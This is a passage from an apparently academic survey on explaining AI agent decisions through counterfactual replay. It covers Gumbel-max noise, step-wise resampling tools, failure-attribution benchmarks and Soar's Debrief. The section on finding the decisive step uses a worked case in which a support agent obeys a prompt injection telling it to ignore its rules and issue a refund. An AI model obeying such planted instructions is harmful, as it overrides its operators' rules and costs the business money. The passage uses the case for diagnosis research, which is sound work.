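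People's judgements follow the effect size model fairly well. In *Causal Judgment in the Wild* (Quillien and Barlev, 2022), 207 Americans rated how far each state that Joe Biden won had caused his victory in the 2020 presidential election. The study calculated the model's scores from tens of thousands of simulated elections in two news organisations' published forecasts. These scores correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings, compared with 0.36 for Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A plain difference in probability also fitted the ratings worse than the model did. Participants rated Georgia above California, which has far more votes but was never in doubt.

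In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues used a more complicated chain of causes, in which hormones in mice affected one another with some probability. A version of the effect size model was again among the best, but no model predicted the full range of the students' answers.

These studies examine which cause people would mention, not what an agent's decision depended on. An investigator looking for a fault should not drop a factor just because it rarely varies. For example, if a pilot fires only when its radar works, and the radar almost always works, the model gives the radar a low score even though the pilot depends on it completely.

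### When correlation misleads

The effect size model uses *interventions*, meaning that it sets *C* from outside instead of observing the value *C* happened to take. Quillien and Lucas point out that a simple correlation gives the same answer only if *E* cannot influence *C* and nothing else influences both. For example, thunder and lightning occur together, but Quillien and Barlev note that producing thunder would not produce lightning.

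CEMA's rollouts partly meet these conditions. The simulator draws each vehicle's destination at random, much as a researcher assigns patients to treatments. If the car changes lanes more often when vehicle 1 is heading for the right turn, vehicle 1's destination probably influenced the car. But the regression uses features of the vehicles' movements, and the lane change can cause some of these. Once the car has moved to an empty lane, it speeds up, which makes vehicle 1 "slower than us". That feature would correlate with lane changes even if vehicle 1's speed had not affected the decision.

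The comparison of rewards has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues liken it to measuring a treatment's effect in a randomised trial, but in a trial chance decides who gets the treatment, whereas here the planner decides when to change lanes. Suppose vehicle 1 brakes in half of the rollouts:

| Vehicle 1 | What the car does | Journey time | Journey time if it had done the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
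| brakes | changes lanes | 12 s | 15 s |
| drives on | stays in lane | 10 s | 11 s |

Changing lanes saves three seconds whenever the car chooses to do it, yet rollouts with a lane change take two seconds longer on average than rollouts without one. Comparing these averages makes the manoeuvre appear to waste time because vehicle 1's braking both prompts the lane change and lengthens the journey. CEMA's answer was correct in its own lane-change scenario, but the procedure doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

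Deliberately changing one thing avoids both problems. The experimenter can run each sampled future twice, once with vehicle 1 braking and once with it driving on, and compare how often the car changes lanes. To find the purpose of the lane change, the experimenter can use a query like AXIS's WHATIF to force the car to change lanes in one copy of each future and stay in its lane in the other. This takes more simulations, because each suspected cause needs its own runs, while one set of CEMA's rollouts serves for all 180 features. A reasonable compromise is to use correlations to identify suspected causes and interventions to test them.

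*Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) provides some evidence for intervening. Howard and Kunze tried to work out which drivers had influenced which in 3,396 scenes from recordings of German motorways. Each scene contained two cars in convoy and a third car in another lane. The correct answer was that the leading car influenced the following one and there were no other links. For each pair of decisions, such as the leader slowing and the follower slowing, they simulated the scene with both decisions, with each one alone, and with neither. If the follower crashes only when the leader slows and the follower does not, the leader's decision probably caused the follower's.

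The best version of this method reached an F1 score of 0.649, where 1 would mean finding every link with no false positives. That was about 0.2 above the best method that only looked for patterns in the recorded movements. The gap makes CEMA look worse than it should, because the pattern-finding methods had only one short recording, while CEMA can sample any number of futures. Howard and Kunze could not rerun the human drivers, so they had to assume that drivers act to avoid collisions. An experimenter who has the agent's own decision process does not need that assumption.

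### Keeping the luck the same

An average over new replays describes what an agent tends to do. After an accident, people may want to know about the one run that happened, such as whether the agent would still have alerted a human that time without the sentence in its instructions. To find out, the experimenter has to change the sentence and keep everything else the same, including the random draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress this distinction in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Running a changed model afresh shows the result of an intervention, while a counterfactual describes how a particular output would have differed.

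In a small example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024), a language model generates a statement that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If the experimenter replaces "blue" with "purple" and the model continues with new random draws, it generates a thank-you to the user for asking. If it reuses the original random draws, it generates a statement that purple is the colour of lavender.

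Reusing the random seed is not enough here, because the rerun starts partway through the answer and would use the random numbers in the wrong places. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator at every token. They also need a rule for how luck and probabilities combine, and they use one called *Gumbel-max*:

1. The model gives each option a probability.
2. For each option, the program draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise with the formula −ln(−ln *u*). Numbers produced this way follow a Gumbel distribution.
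3. It adds each option's noise to the natural logarithm of that option's probability.
4. It chooses the option with the highest total.

Each option wins exactly as often as its probability requires, so the rule doesn't change how the agent behaves overall. For a variant, the experimenter calculates the new probabilities and adds the old noise. Take an imaginary pilot that chooses among three actions partly at random, and a variant without the belief that the bogey is hostile:

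| Action | Noise | Original probability | Total | Probability in the variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 0.20 | 0.60 | **−0.31** | 0.20 | −1.41 |
| approach | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| turn away | 1.10 | 0.10 | −1.20 | 0.30 | **−0.10** |

The pilot fired, but it would have turned away without the belief. Most new replays of the variant would not have shown this, because the pilot approaches in half of them.

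If nobody saved the noise, the experimenter can infer it. The simplest way is to draw noise repeatedly and keep only the draws that would have made the pilot fire in the original situation. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a more efficient method for text, called hindsight Gumbel sampling. The answer is then a set of probabilities, which for this pilot are 33% for firing, 37% for approaching and 30% for turning away. New replays would give 20%, 50% and 30%. Firing is less likely in new replays because they don't take into account the recorded decision, which is evidence that the noise favoured firing.

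Gumbel-max also has a property called *counterfactual stability*, which means the decision can change only to an option whose probability has grown by a larger factor than that of the original choice. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model picks A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a changed input raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the model is certain to pick A again with the same noise, although a run with new noise would pick B 30% of the time.

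Holding the random noise fixed also helps an experimenter who wants only the average effect. If a factor has no influence on the probabilities, the same noise always produces the same decision, so the false alarms disappear. In the alert example, where the rate falls from 90% to 60%, pairing each original run with a variant run that uses the same noise gives the same precision with about a third fewer runs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses this method to compare models, including Llama 1B and Llama 8B, by having them choose each token with shared noise.

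### Replaying a network controller

When a language-model agent controls equipment, chance affects both the agent's behaviour and its environment. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) deals with both in an agent that runs a 5G base station. An operator writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent chooses settings such as the number of devices and how the station shares capacity among them. The agent then receives measurements of the network's speeds and delays and summarises them. Afterwards the operator may wonder what would have happened with a different request.

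The agent picks its tokens by Gumbel-max sampling, so the random noise behind its choices is recorded. Nobody can record the random events in the network, such as interference and bursts of traffic. The researchers therefore used a simplified simulator of the base station and trained a neural network to infer the simulator's random inputs from the agent's actions and the measurements that followed. They then reran the agent on the new request with its recorded noise, ran the simulator with the inferred inputs, and had the agent write a new report, again with the same noise.

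The researchers compared inferring the luck in the original run with running everything afresh on the full system, which was itself a detailed simulation. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged which method's report was closer to the correct one, choosing inferred luck in 92 and the fresh run in 8. The average error in predicted speeds was 0.15 with inferred luck and 0.28 with a fresh run. The correct reports came from rerunning the full system with its original random seed, so the test favoured methods that hold luck fixed. Even so, inferring luck gave better results with a cruder simulator, so it must have recovered some real information about the conditions in the original run.

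### What fixed luck assumes

Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for combining luck and probabilities can produce identical behaviour but disagree about what would have happened. In the alert example, the agent sends an alert in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 60 without it. If those 60 runs are all among the 90, then 30 of the 90 alerts, or 33%, depended on the sentence. But if all 10 runs that had no alert with the sentence would have had one without it, then only 50 of the 90 alerts would have happened anyway, and 40, or 44%, depended on the sentence. More replays can't show which is right, because both possibilities predict the same 90 and 60.

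With two options, Gumbel-max always gives the 33%. That figure is a fact about the agent if the developer built it to choose by Gumbel-max, but an assumption if the experimenter applies the rule afterwards to an agent that chooses some other way. The difference in probability, 0.30, is the same in either case.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that holding token-level noise fixed can preserve the agent's choice of token rather than the meaning of that choice. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. An experimenter wants to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Fixed noise always favours the token the agent originally picked, so it makes facing the lion more likely, even though the agent was cautious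 with the bear.

The remedy is to describe the recorded action in more general terms, here as "cautious", and carry that description over to the new situation. The method infers the luck behind the description rather than the token, works out how likely a cautious action is in the jungle, and then chooses among the actions that fit. In a choice-based game and two writing tasks, this kept the meaning of the original action more consistently than reusing token-level noise did. Averaged over all the luck that could have occurred, the answers also match what new replays of the variant would give, as they should for any such method.

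The method needs only samples from the model, so it works with hosted models, whose providers don't reveal the noise. But someone has to choose the description. "Cautious" and "stays where it is" both describe hiding from a bear, and they could lead to different predictions about the lion.

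## Finding the decisive step in a long run

The methods so far start from a decision that someone has already picked out. After a run of fifty steps, it may not be obvious which decision to ask about. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a prompt injection, an instruction planted in text the agent will read. The injection tells the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but the agent decided on it one step earlier, so a developer who studies only the call will learn very little.

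Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, looks for the important step by replaying the run from each step in turn. It offers five interventions, which an investigator could apply to the refund like this:

| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent decides again, with new random draws | See whether it chooses the refund again |
| Force an action | The investigator picks the action | Make the agent decline |
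| Replace an observation | A tool returns a different result | Make the lookup show an order too old to refund |
| Edit the history | The agent sees different earlier messages | Delete the planted instruction |
| Switch the policy | Another model takes over from this step | See whether that model also pays |

After any of these, the agent makes all its later decisions again. Those decisions are partly random, so the tool runs many rollouts from each step and reports how often they end badly, with a confidence interval. It locates the cause by resampling, which doesn't require the investigator to know what the agent should have done. Resampling only tests whether the run still ends in a refund when the agent decides again.

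### Why an irrelevant step seems to matter

Suppose an agent that reads this message decides to pay 60% of the time, and always carries out its decision. In the recorded run it paid. Resampling each step would give these results:

| Step resampled | Rollouts that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Decide to refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
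| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup shouldn't matter, because the agent looks up the order whatever it goes on to decide. Its measured effect is still the same as the decision's, because a rollout that starts at the lookup also includes a new decision.

Shah addresses this with a *point-of-commitment rule*, which identifies the cause as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, deciding again no longer rescues the run. In the refund example, the rule correctly picks the decision.

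Comparing neighbouring rows would give the same answer. The risk of a refund is still 60% when the replay keeps only the recorded lookup, and rises to 100% when it also keeps the recorded decision, so the whole increase comes from the decision. If the risk rose at several steps in a longer run, the comparison would show each of them, whereas the rule picks only one.

### Where the rule can mislead

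Which step the rule identifies as the cause can depend on how many rollouts the investigator runs. Suppose the agent backs out 5% of the time when it reaches the tool call. With 20 rollouts from that step, about one would avoid the refund, which is too few for the interval to exclude zero. With 400, about 20 would avoid it and the interval would exclude zero, so the rule would identify the call as the cause instead of the decision. Setting a minimum effect size in advance would prevent this.

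The rule also finds nothing if the agent obeys the planted instruction every time. All the rollouts then end in a refund, so resampling shows no effect at any step, even though the instruction in the message is the cause. Resampling can only find steps where the agent might have chosen differently. To explain a mistake the agent always makes, the investigator has to change something else, for example by deleting the instruction.

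The latest chance to avoid a failure may also be far from where the failure began. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent that skips the company's refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 would repair the run. If the agent sometimes got the amount right without reading the policy, the rule would pick step 40, and the developer might never notice the skipped policy.

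### Failures that take two mistakes

Resampling one step at a time gives confusing numbers when a failure needs two mistakes. In one of Shah's test cases, a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and the reported total implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling from the earlier step onward avoids the bad outcome in 91% of rollouts. Keeping the earlier mistake and resampling from the later step onward avoids it in 70%. These reductions in risk add up to 161 percentage points, but resampling everything lowers the risk by only 91.

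Shapley values divide that 0.91 among the steps. A step counts as present when the replay keeps its recorded action. The risk is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with neither mistake kept, 0.30 with one, and 1 with both. Each mistake therefore adds 0.21 if it is added first and 0.70 if it is added second, for an average of 0.455. Shah's sampled estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. Before rounding, the three estimates added up to 0.909, close to the exact 0.91.

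In the other test case, the middle of three steps was pivotal, and the point-of-commitment rule found it. Both cases are small artificial models in which Shah built in the cause. They show that the calculations work, but not that the tool can find the cause of a real agent's failure.

The tool's results also depend on how accurately it restores the middle of a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that Shah proposes an action-match rate but reports no figure for it. Their experiment shows how a restored run can differ from the original without being noticed. They saved 24 states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model. Five copies of each saved state always behaved identically to one another, but they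 differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved states had left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every difference. The script always retried failed calls, so the final grades never changed, but a language model might have reacted differently to a failed call. An investigator should compare replays with the original run, because replays can agree with one another and still all be wrong.

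### Deleting one document

In a search agent's run, the important event may be something the agent read. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (*Bridge Evidence*, 2026) removed one passage at a time from an agent's search results and replayed the rest of the run. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and read up to ten passages after each search. The researchers used 1,000 questions and excluded 74 runs that ended after one turn, which left 23,322 deletions to analyse.

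They compared two measures of a passage's value:

- **Apparent usefulness** is how much the passage improves a model's answer when the model sees only that passage and the question.
- **Causal effect** combines three consequences of deleting the passage: a worse final answer, a next search that finds less of the relevant evidence, and more turns.

The two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, one question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage didn't mention the governor's party, but it gave the agent the name to search for next, Linda Lingle. The researchers call such passages *bridge evidence*, and 35.7% of the passages were of this kind.

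That percentage is less informative than it looks. Only 3.3% of passages improved the answer on their own, so almost any passage with a causal effect counted as a bridge. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that two unrelated measures would have produced 35.6%. They also repeated the comparison with the scores search software uses to rank passages and got 27.2%, after leaving out the 59% of cases in which two ranking scores disagreed.

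A more serious problem is that there was no control in which the agent replayed the run with nothing deleted. The researchers set the temperature to 0 but acknowledge that the agent's behavior may still have varied. A passage could also count as helpful merely because deleting it led to one more turn. On average, final answers were slightly better after a deletion (by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), which would be odd if more than a third of the passages were really helpful. Some of the apparent effects may have occurred because small changes in the prompt sent the agent in a different direction. Such noise would also push the correlation towards zero.

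There is better evidence that agents pick up useful names from what they read. Names and other entities typical of the relevant passages appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant passages. The researchers deleted nothing for this comparison, so it supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

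Replaying a 50-step run from every step, with 20 rollouts per step, would take about 25,500 model calls, or 21 hours at three seconds per call. Asking a language model which step in the transcript went wrong can take one call.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test of this approach, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. In the skipped-policy example, this definition picks step 5, while the point-of-commitment rule may pick step 40. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive error from the step where the agent first went off course in a way that led to the failure, which may come even earlier.

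The definition describes an intervention, but nobody carried out the corrections. Three experts labelled the runs by reading them, which took 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. A judge that disagrees with a label may therefore have found another step whose correction would have repaired the run.

The best GPT-4o judge for identifying agents named the right one in 53.5% of cases, while the best for identifying steps found the right one in 14.2%. On the longest transcripts, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero. Newer methods do much better:

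| Source | Test | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | Best GPT-4o judge | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When | One reading, three newer models | 14.7–17.9% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When | DeFA | 48.9–52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | Who&When | One reading, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | Who&When | CoLFA | 44.6–46.7% |
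| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | CoLFA | 21.8–23.6% |

Both of the newer methods organise the transcript before judging it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces how errors spread. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result and shows the judge the linked steps in detail, with only an outline of the rest. But organising the transcript accounts for the smaller part of CoLFA's improvement. When Luo and colleagues kept CoLFA's instructions to the judge but supplied the full, unorganised transcript, two models found the right step in 37% and 39% of the Who&When runs. The same models found it in 17% and 10% with the plain one-reading method, and in 45% and 47% with the whole of CoLFA. With the plain method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 2 of the 58 runs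 from Who&When's hand-built system, although it named the right agent in 62% of them.

Some judges also propose corrections and predict whether the agent would have solved the problem with them. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved accuracy on Who&When this way, but it does not rerun the agent to check the predictions.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by creating the failures themselves. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. DeFA found the right step in up to 80.3% of a sample of these. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports 88.5% for a small program trained on such failures, but only 27.1% when it was trained and tested on naturally occurring failures.

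Part of that gap may be due to the amount of training data, which included 6,257 failures with planted errors and only 218 natural ones. But the program found about 87% of the planted errors even when the researchers hid the content words in each step, so it may have learned to recognise how planted errors are written, which would not help with natural failures.

### Runs with no decisive step

Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 failed runs by an agent that handled simulated airline and retail customers. For each run, they looked for the earliest change to the company's database after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 runs (11%) contained such a change. In the others, the agent typically gave up or passed the customer to a human while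 the task was still possible.

For these runs, Naagarajan and Streif used the point where the agent gave up as the label, which is usually at the end. On three sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step, regardless of what the run contains, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. On the failures with a verified step, the rule's accuracy fell to nearly chance. The share of failures with a verifiable step also varies widely, reaching 87% for a different agent on telecoms tasks. When an agent gives up, asking why it stopped is more useful, and an investigator can answer that by removing factors from the situation at that point.

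### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A model can also read the transcript and suggest a hypothesis to test by replay. In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, a model reads a failed run from a simulated shop's back office, then names one step and a replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step and carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues from there five times. As a control, the agent also continues five times from the same step with its original action. The score is the difference in success rates between the two sets of runs.

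The control matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. The best model improved the success rate by 51 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

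One 44-step run failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete:

| Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original action |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Send a different email at step 43 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Two different steps could repair this run, so a benchmark with a single correct label would have marked one of them wrong. The results also suggest that it is unsafe to test the middle of a run and discard half the steps. The agent never succeeded when it kept its original actions through step 34 and continued from there, but it succeeded three times out of five when it did the same from step 42. Five rollouts are too few to measure these rates precisely, but the chance of recovery clearly need not fall steadily as a run goes on, because a later restart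 can preserve good decisions as well as bad ones.

Agreement with other models was an imperfect predictor of repair scores. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as the others most often, but it ranked eighth when Canale and Soulis scored the repairs. It therefore makes sense to have a model suggest a few steps and then test those by replay. For a 50-step run, testing three steps near the middle, with 20 rollouts of each replacement and 20 of each original action, would take about 3,000 calls, or two and a half hours. Testing only a few steps saves calls, but replay cannot show whether an untested step was important.

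## Leaving out implementation detail

Debrief's explanations leave out the rules that ran, partly because a replay shows only which decision follows from which situation, not the steps in between. If a developer rewrote the rules but the pilot still made the same decisions in the same situations, the explanations would stay the same.

### How chunking drops the rules in between

Chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, removes the rules from Debrief's memory of a replay. Debrief runs the copy of the pilot inside a subgoal. When the copy selects an operator, Debrief's monitoring rules pass the result up to the level above, and Soar builds a chunk. To find the chunk's conditions, Soar works backwards from the result through the rules that led to it and collects everything they used that existed before the subgoal began.

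Suppose the pilot reached its decision with three rules (invented here for illustration):

1. If the bogey is hostile and the rules of engagement allow an attack, mark it as a legal target.
2. If the fighter has contact with a legal target and has chosen an intercept path, mark the target as ready.
3. If the primary threat is ready, start using weapons.

Soar begins with rule 3. It keeps "primary threat" because that fact was already in the recalled state. "Ready" came from rule 2, so Soar goes back to that rule and keeps the contact and the intercept path. "Legal target" came from rule 1, so Soar keeps the hostility and the permission to attack from that rule. The chunk contains these five facts and omits the labels "legal target" and "ready", along with any rule that ran without contributing to the result. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a page of the current Soar manual,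 one chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings in some real-world agents.

### The chunk for the weapons decision

Johnson printed the chunk that Debrief formed when it first checked the weapons decision. Its conditions come before an arrow and its effect comes after:

| Part of the chunk | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `goal`, `operator`, `state` | Debrief has a goal, a selected operator and a state to work on |
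| `test-operator-applicability` | The operator is Debrief's test of what the pilot would select |
| `expected-operator employ-weapons` | The test is about starting to use weapons |
| `expected-step *none*` | Apparently, the test does not look for a particular step within that operator |
| `problem-space intercept` | The pilot is carrying out an intercept |
| `simulated-state`, `local-state` | The facts below come from the restored copy of the pilot's state |
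| `bogey <b1>` | There is a bogey, and `<b1>` can stand for any bogey |
| `intention known-hostile` | The bogey is known to be hostile |
| `roe-achieved *yes*` | The rules of engagement allow an attack on it |
| `intercept-geometry-selected *yes*` | The pilot has chosen a path for the intercept |
| `contact *yes*` | The fighter has contact with the bogey |
| `primary-threat <b1>` | The same bogey is the primary threat |
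| → `applicable-operator employ-weapons` | If all this holds, the pilot would start using its weapons |

The rows from "known to be hostile" to "primary threat" contain the five reasons that Debrief gives the user. The rows above them are mostly Debrief's own record-keeping, so the printed chunk would be a poor explanation. Debrief also cannot read the chunk, so it finds the five facts by removing them from the state.

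The chunk can also leave out a real reason. When several operators are possible, a Soar program uses preference rules to choose among them. Soar's designers traditionally assumed that these preferences affected only how efficiently a program found an answer, so chunks omitted them. According to the manual, however, some programs need them to get the right answer. Suppose the pilot could either fire or fly closer, and a preference rule ranks firing higher when the bogey is in range. Being in range is then a reason for firing, but the chunk would omit it. Removing it from the state might not reveal it either, because the chunk would still match and Debrief would accept its answer without running the pilot again. Current versions of Soar can trace the preferences that affected a choice.

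### Someone has to supply the vocabulary

The permission to attack appears in the chunk even though it is a conclusion the pilot drew earlier. It counts as a reason because the developer listed it among the attributes to record. If the developer had recorded only the grounds for it, the pilot would have had to draw the conclusion again during the replay, and Soar would have traced the decision back to the electronic identification and the E2C's confirmation. The same program would have given a more detailed explanation, so the boundary between a reason and an implementation detail depends on the developer's list.

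The developer also chooses whether to record a measurement or a named condition. Older versions of Soar copied exact values into chunks. The manual describes an arithmetic program that learned 1,263 chunks in version 9.4, each tied to particular digits, and 8 in version 9.6, which can use variables and comparisons. If Debrief had recorded the bogey's distance as 38.2 km, a chunk of the older kind could have required exactly that distance. An attribute such as "in missile range: yes" avoids this problem and is easier for a user to understand.

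An explanation that leaves out rules can still be hard to read. Debrief's mission summary includes the statement "I performed a maintain-ta". "Maintain-ta" appears to be the name of an operator for maintaining the "target aspect", a term used elsewhere in the summary. Debrief's language generator had 259 words and phrases for 66 types of event, and someone had to write a readable phrase for each type.

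CEMA, which samples possible futures to explain a self-driving car, also needs a vocabulary. It describes each vehicle by yes-or-no features:

- whether it speeds up, slows down or keeps its speed
- whether it is faster than, slower than or as fast as the car to be explained
- whether it stops
- which manoeuvre and which longer action take up most of the period

The features for acceleration and speed use averages, so a car that brakes and then speeds up by the same amount could count as keeping its speed. CEMA reduces this problem by splitting each simulated future in two at the start of the manoeuvre, but braking and speeding up can still cancel out within either part. Gyevnar and colleagues call the translation into features a crucial step that developers must redo for each domain. They also cite *Tactical-Level Explanation Is Not Enough* (2022), which found that explaining lane changes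 only in terms of manoeuvres had little effect on drivers' trust. They conclude that explanations need finer details, such as relative position or acceleration. But their own features include no position or distance, so CEMA's explanations could not include the fact that the car ahead was too close.

AXIS, in which a language model queries a driving simulator, uses named actions. Each is a small program with a start condition, a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and an end condition. "Change lanes", for example, might require a free neighbouring lane and end when the car is in it. To label a recording, AXIS looks for an action whose conditions fit the car's movements. The researchers wrote the high-level actions by hand. A simpler, low-level set only records whether the car is accelerating, braking or turning.

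### One stop at different levels of detail

Gyevnár and colleagues print the text that AXIS gives its language model for the scenario in which vehicle 0 stops because vehicle 1 has stopped for a hidden vehicle 2. The recording lasts about six and a half seconds at 20 steps per second.

| Level | Vehicle 0 | Vehicle 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 43 positions and 43 speeds, with the speed rising from 7.5 to 9.9 m/s and then falling to 0 | 43 positions and 43 speeds, with the speed falling from 6.6 m/s to 0 and then rising to 1.5 |
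| Basic movements | accelerates, decelerates from step 73, keeps its speed from step 121 | decelerates, keeps its speed from step 62, accelerates from step 117 |
| Manoeuvres | follows its lane, gives way from step 73, stops at step 121 | gives way, stops at step 62, gives way again from step 117 |

The middle level is misleading because "keeps its speed" describes two cars that are standing still. The manoeuvres are the clearest, and they are also better factors to vary in a replay. If an experimenter changed one of vehicle 1's 43 recorded speeds, vehicle 0 would probably still stop, because the neighbouring values would still show vehicle 1 braking. Changing each measurement separately might therefore suggest that vehicle 1 was irrelevant. Making vehicle 1 drive on instead of giving way is a large enough change to show whether vehicle 0 was reacting to it.

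The times are worth keeping at any level of detail. Vehicle 0 began to brake at step 73, but vehicle 2 did not come into view until step 100, more than a second later. Without the times, "vehicle 0 gave way to vehicle 2" would wrongly suggest that vehicle 0 had seen vehicle 2 before braking.

### Which descriptions helped the language models

Gyevnár and colleagues also tested which descriptions helped a language model explain the driving correctly. They varied whether the model received a description of the road layout, the measurements, the low-level actions and the high-level actions, and whether it had to write a very short explanation or a fuller one. They tried every combination in three scenarios, with one question each, and calculated Shapley values for the correctness scores.

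High-level actions consistently helped both models. The larger model, GPT-4.1, made better use of the measurements and road layout, and did better with fuller explanations. The smaller model, Llama 3.3-70B, benefited more from the low-level actions and did better when it had to be brief. In the main tests, the researchers therefore gave the larger models measurements and high-level actions, and gave Llama high-level and low-level actions but no measurements.

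Three questions are a small sample, and the scoring may have favoured manoeuvres. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert description such as "Vehicle 1 cut in front of it", which is easier to match with an explanation in similar terms. The result is still plausible, because with a list of manoeuvres the explaining model doesn't have to work them out from dozens of coordinates.

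AXIS also instructs the model to leave out raw data and the identification numbers of roads and lanes. The same judge often rated the explanations as less satisfying and complete because they lacked exact times and distances. The researchers suspect that people would find such details superfluous.

### What a filtered explanation can miss

Debrief's explanations cannot include a factor that its developer did not record. CEMA may identify the wrong factor, which is worse. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes because it detects vehicle 1's turn signal. CEMA has no feature for signals, but cars that signal usually slow down and turn, so its explanation would probably cite the slowing or the turn. The passenger would find this believable, even though the car had not reacted to either.

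The filter can also hide a programming fault. Core and colleagues point out that a rule's conditions may include both genuine requirements, such as having ammunition, and internal record-keeping, such as a check that stops the rule from firing twice. Users rarely need to know about the record-keeping, but it can contain bugs. For example, a pilot might set a marker when it fires, and a bug might prevent the program from clearing it, so the pilot fails to fire at the next bogey. If the marker is not in the developer's list, Debrief restores the situation without it, and the replayed pilot fires. The check that the decision recurs then fails, so the developer learns that something is missing from the record but not what it is. The developer would find the marker much faster by tracing the rules.

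Removing detail also does not explain why an action was taken. Core and colleagues give the example of soldiers who throw a grenade into a room before they enter. A fixed list of steps would contain no reason for the throw, so adding words to the vocabulary would not help explain it.

An investigator can at least show that the reason is missing. In a variant where the soldiers know that the room is empty, a fixed list of steps would still make them throw the grenade, so the throw cannot depend on whether anyone is inside. Core and colleagues prefer programs that represent what each action requires and what it achieves. For instance, entering could require that nobody in the room can shoot, and throwing the grenade could achieve that. A planner with this information could report the purpose of the throw, and should skip it when the room is empty.

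Even a program that represents purposes can report only the ones its designer included. CEMA can report only the parts of the car's reward (acceleration along and across the road, collisions, journey time and reaching the destination), so it could never report that a car changed lanes out of courtesy.

### Rebuilding the explanation from domain knowledge

Some researchers supply the missing reasons from a separate source. In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1989) treated explaining a result as a problem in its own right, and their system, REX, had its own knowledge base for solving it. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the program's reasoning substantially and add information about the subject. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the *line of reasoning* a program followed from the *line of explanation* someone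 constructs afterwards. Human experts remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps with related knowledge, for example from textbooks. Wick suggests that this may be one reason their explanations are so good.

A tool called RIETO shows how this can work in detail. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built it to explain plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. RIETO ignores how the plan came about and uses only the problem, the finished plan and a collection of rules from textbooks, catalogues and experts. When a user asks why a setting has a certain value, it chooses a rule in four steps:

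1. Find the rules whose conclusions concern that setting.
2. Keep those whose conditions hold for this part and machine.
3. Keep those whose conclusions agree with the plan.
4. Choose the rule that fits the case most specifically.

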